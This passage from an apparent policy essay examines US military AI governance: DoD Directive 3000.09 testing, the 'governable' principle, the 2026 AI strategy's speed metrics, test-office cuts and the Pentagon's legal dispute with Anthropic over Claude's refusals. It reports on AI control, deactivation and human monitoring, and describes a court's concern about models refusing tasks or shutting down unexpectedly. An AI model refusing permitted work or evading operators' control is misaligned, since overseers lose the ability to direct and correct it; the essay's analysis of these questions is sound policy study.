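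| A jammer that disrupts enemy radios on its own without physical force | Autonomous, but non-lethal | No |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It probably would not cover a planning program that recommends targets to a staff officer, unless the program were part of a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

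### What testing must show

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from an operator.

If a commander lets a drone search a ten-by-ten-kilometer square for half an hour and it finds a tank one kilometer outside, it should hold its fire or request permission to attack. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it has to give up the target. This is easy to test on a range. A harder case is a drone that has left the square but calculates from false navigation signals that it is still inside. It would attack in the wrong place even though its software applied the limit correctly to the position it had calculated. Testers have to anticipate such cases, and the directive lists false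 signals, decoys and jamming among the possible causes of failure.

Several of the directive's requirements fill gaps in DARPA's 1983 plan, which did not provide for retesting software after it changed. Testers must check that a change has not weakened critical safety features, and they may have to test the whole weapon again. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed. Before fielding, the developers must demonstrate that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The radar crews in DARPA's 1983 example could not do this in the field.

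The directive also addresses goal specification by defining an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A weapon could therefore meet every written requirement and still fail, a possibility that worried Wiener in 1960 and Parnas in 1985. The directive's definition of failure also requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon that never fires does not count as a success. This differs from Weld and Etzioni's 1994 scheme, in which an agent that did nothing satisfied every constraint.

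The directive states the problem well but gives no method for turning a commander's intentions into test cases. Testers need such cases because they can measure how far a drone strayed but cannot measure intentions directly.

### The "governable" principle

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2023 directive applies them to AI in weapons. "Responsible" means that people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the system. "Equitable" means that the department tries to minimize unintended bias. A system is traceable if the relevant staff understand it and can audit its methods and data. A reliable system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.

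"Governable" is the closest of the five principles to control research. Under it, the department promises to build AI that fulfills its intended functions and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". It also promises to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

A deactivation switch is ordinary engineering as long as the signal gets through. Detecting an unintended consequence is much harder because it requires an account of what people did intend, which someone else has to supply for run-time assurance to work. The principle requires a solution to this problem of goal specification, but covers it in a single clause, as something the department "will" design.

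The directive at least tells the under secretary for research and the department's chief AI officer to develop "concrete, testable requirements" from the principles. It also puts the under secretary in charge of setting research priorities, including new methods of verification and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. This is a clear official request for control research. In terms of the sociology of undone science, an institution identified the need itself, without waiting for activists to complain.

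### Following the money and the staff

Only Congress can appropriate money, so the directive's lack of a budget proves little by itself. A requirement can still create demand for research if a program has to meet it and doesn't know how. For years the directive created little such demand. As of March 2019, more than six years after the first version, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 an official said that the department had started the review process but that the details were classified.

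DARPA's recent assurance programs did some of the research the rules call for, and ASIMOV comes close to a testable version of the principles. But the rules may not have prompted this work. Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy both began before 2020, and their managers had technical reasons to want them. The 2012 directive may have encouraged both programs, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

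The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, contains the clearest recent request for control research. It orders agencies to "prioritize" research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", which leaves out goal specification because the objectives are already set.

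The memorandum specifies no funding amount or deadline for this research. It does set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI, and it calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

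Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have revised the text quietly, as it did in April with its doctrine on choosing targets.

Meanwhile, the office with the most independent role in testing had shrunk. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, the year of the Strategic Computing plan, to check whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Under the 2023 directive, the office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programs and judges whether the results justify confidence. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive. He argued that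 some of the office's work was redundant and not required by law, and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

The armed services run most tests themselves, and the directive still requires them to do so despite the cut. But the central office kept its duties under the directive with half the staff, while the number of autonomous weapons was growing. A service that wants a weapon has less reason to look for its faults than an office that gains nothing from buying it.

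Spending on the weapons rose. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. The expected saving from the test office equals about 2 percent of that. The total covers aircraft, vessels, vehicles and software, and does not list testing or control research separately. Some of the money certainly pays for tests, because the services normally test a weapon as part of developing it. Research on new testing methods is easier to overlook in such a total, since no single weapon program has to pay for it.

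### What the 2026 strategy rewards

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a name the administration now also uses for the Department of Defense. The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from a chatbot service for three million staff to AI agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It requires each project to show progress every month and to hold its first demonstration for users within six months. By comparison, DARPA's 1983 plan spaced its computer vision objectives two years apart.

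The strategy's measures of success are unusually explicit:

- The chief AI office must track how fast each project deploys its systems and how long each cycle of operation takes.
- It must measure how much people use the systems and what effect they have on missions. Decisions about future funding will rest "principally" on these measures.
- Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which becomes a primary criterion for buying them.

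Suppose two teams build software that identifies vehicles in drone video. One team releases its version after 30 days, with four errors in every 100 identifications. The other tests for another 90 days and cuts the errors to one in 100. At 1,000 identifications a day, the first version will make 90,000 identifications before the second is released, and 3,600 of them will be wrong. The first team will score much higher on speed and use. The second could still score higher on mission impact, but only if somebody finds the errors and traces their effects.

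The first team's users also had three months of help that the other team's users did not. That help was probably worth 3,600 mistakes if people used the identifications to sort old video, but probably not if they used them to choose what to bomb. The strategy applies the same measures to office software and battle management, although errors have very different consequences in each.

Hegseth answers such doubts by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive some of its testing rules.

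The department did make one property of AI models a measured requirement. The chief AI office had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which the strategy contrasts with ideological tuning, and make them a primary criterion for buying models. Objectivity is no easier to define than controllability, yet the strategy has no equivalent benchmark for whether a model stops when told to or recognizes that it has misunderstood an order. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the document does not mention ethical use.

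### Speed as a form of safety

The department's case for speed is stronger than its slogans suggest. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Hegseth pointed to Ukraine as a lesson in how quickly forces must adapt their systems. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A drone that passes two years of tests may face a kind of jamming that didn't exist when the tests began. Soldiers can also die in enemy drone attacks while defenses against them await approval.

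Two days earlier, Hegseth had signed a memorandum on defenses against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. These are reasonable ways to save time, and the memorandum counts delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

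Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. The critics of missile defense argued in the 1980s that nobody could trust complex software without trying it in actual use. Combat provides that test, with a real enemy and conditions no test range can copy. But in combat, people learn about a fault only after it has done damage, and only if somebody records it. Rare failures may not appear until the armed forces own thousands of the weapons.

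The independence of the testers matters more under this approach. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people responsible for expanding the use of autonomous weapons would also judge whether the weapons were ready. The department aims to establish a path to the command by October 2027. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on 2 December that the command's planners had received new deadlines.

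Some calls for caution come from inside the armed forces. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but he told a conference that people must have confidence "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Senator Gallego's office published six questions for Hegseth about the coming directive, including how it would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

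The Pentagon's own targeting doctrine contains a similar warning. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers the version the department approved in April. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", instead of a person starting each action. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

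Both statements can be true, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present. But having people monitor actions instead of starting them brings back the arrangement that the Pilot's Associate managers rejected because people are bad at monitoring. Research on making such monitoring work would be control research, and the doctrine evidently anticipates a need for it.

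### The dispute with Anthropic

The most public argument about military AI in 2026 was over Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Claude was already running on classified government networks. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked to exclude two military uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote its reason for the first exclusion, that current models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons".

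The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, a condition its January strategy required in all contracts for AI services. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California overturned one of them. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". The judge found that the law in question applied to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

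On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated the product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority considered Anthropic's motive irrelevant because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function.

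The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after the department installed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited Claude's supposed refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had later resolved. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

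The practical worry is reasonable, since no commander wants to discover in battle that a supplier has ruled out part of the plan. The legal reasoning is more doubtful, because every supplier trains its model to do some things and refuse others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely, but the ruling still stood in late November.

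The department and Anthropic meant different things by control. The department wanted control over its supplier, so that no company could decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons concerned human control over the machine. When Claude refuses to pick a target, the department sees a tool failing to follow its operators' orders, while Anthropic regards the refusal as a limit on a machine not yet reliable enough for the job.

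Authority over how a model may be used does not make its behavior controllable. If the Pentagon could remove every restriction from a model, the model would be no better at telling a soldier from a farmer. A supplier's veto would not make weapons controllable in general either. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies in its classified systems, and Anthropic's limits did not apply to any of them.

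Trump's June memorandum covers both kinds of control in one paragraph. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and bars companies from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. In principle, this could affect a supplier of unreliable AI as well as one that imposes limits. But showing that a supplier has refused a use is easy, while proving that a model is insufficiently controllable would take the kind of tests that the research is supposed to produce.

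Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 statement that the company had offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. This is only Anthropic's side of a contract dispute that was still under way. If it is accurate, the department passed up control research that a leading developer was ready to do. The disagreement over who should set the limits would explain that decision at least as well as any deadline or demonstration.
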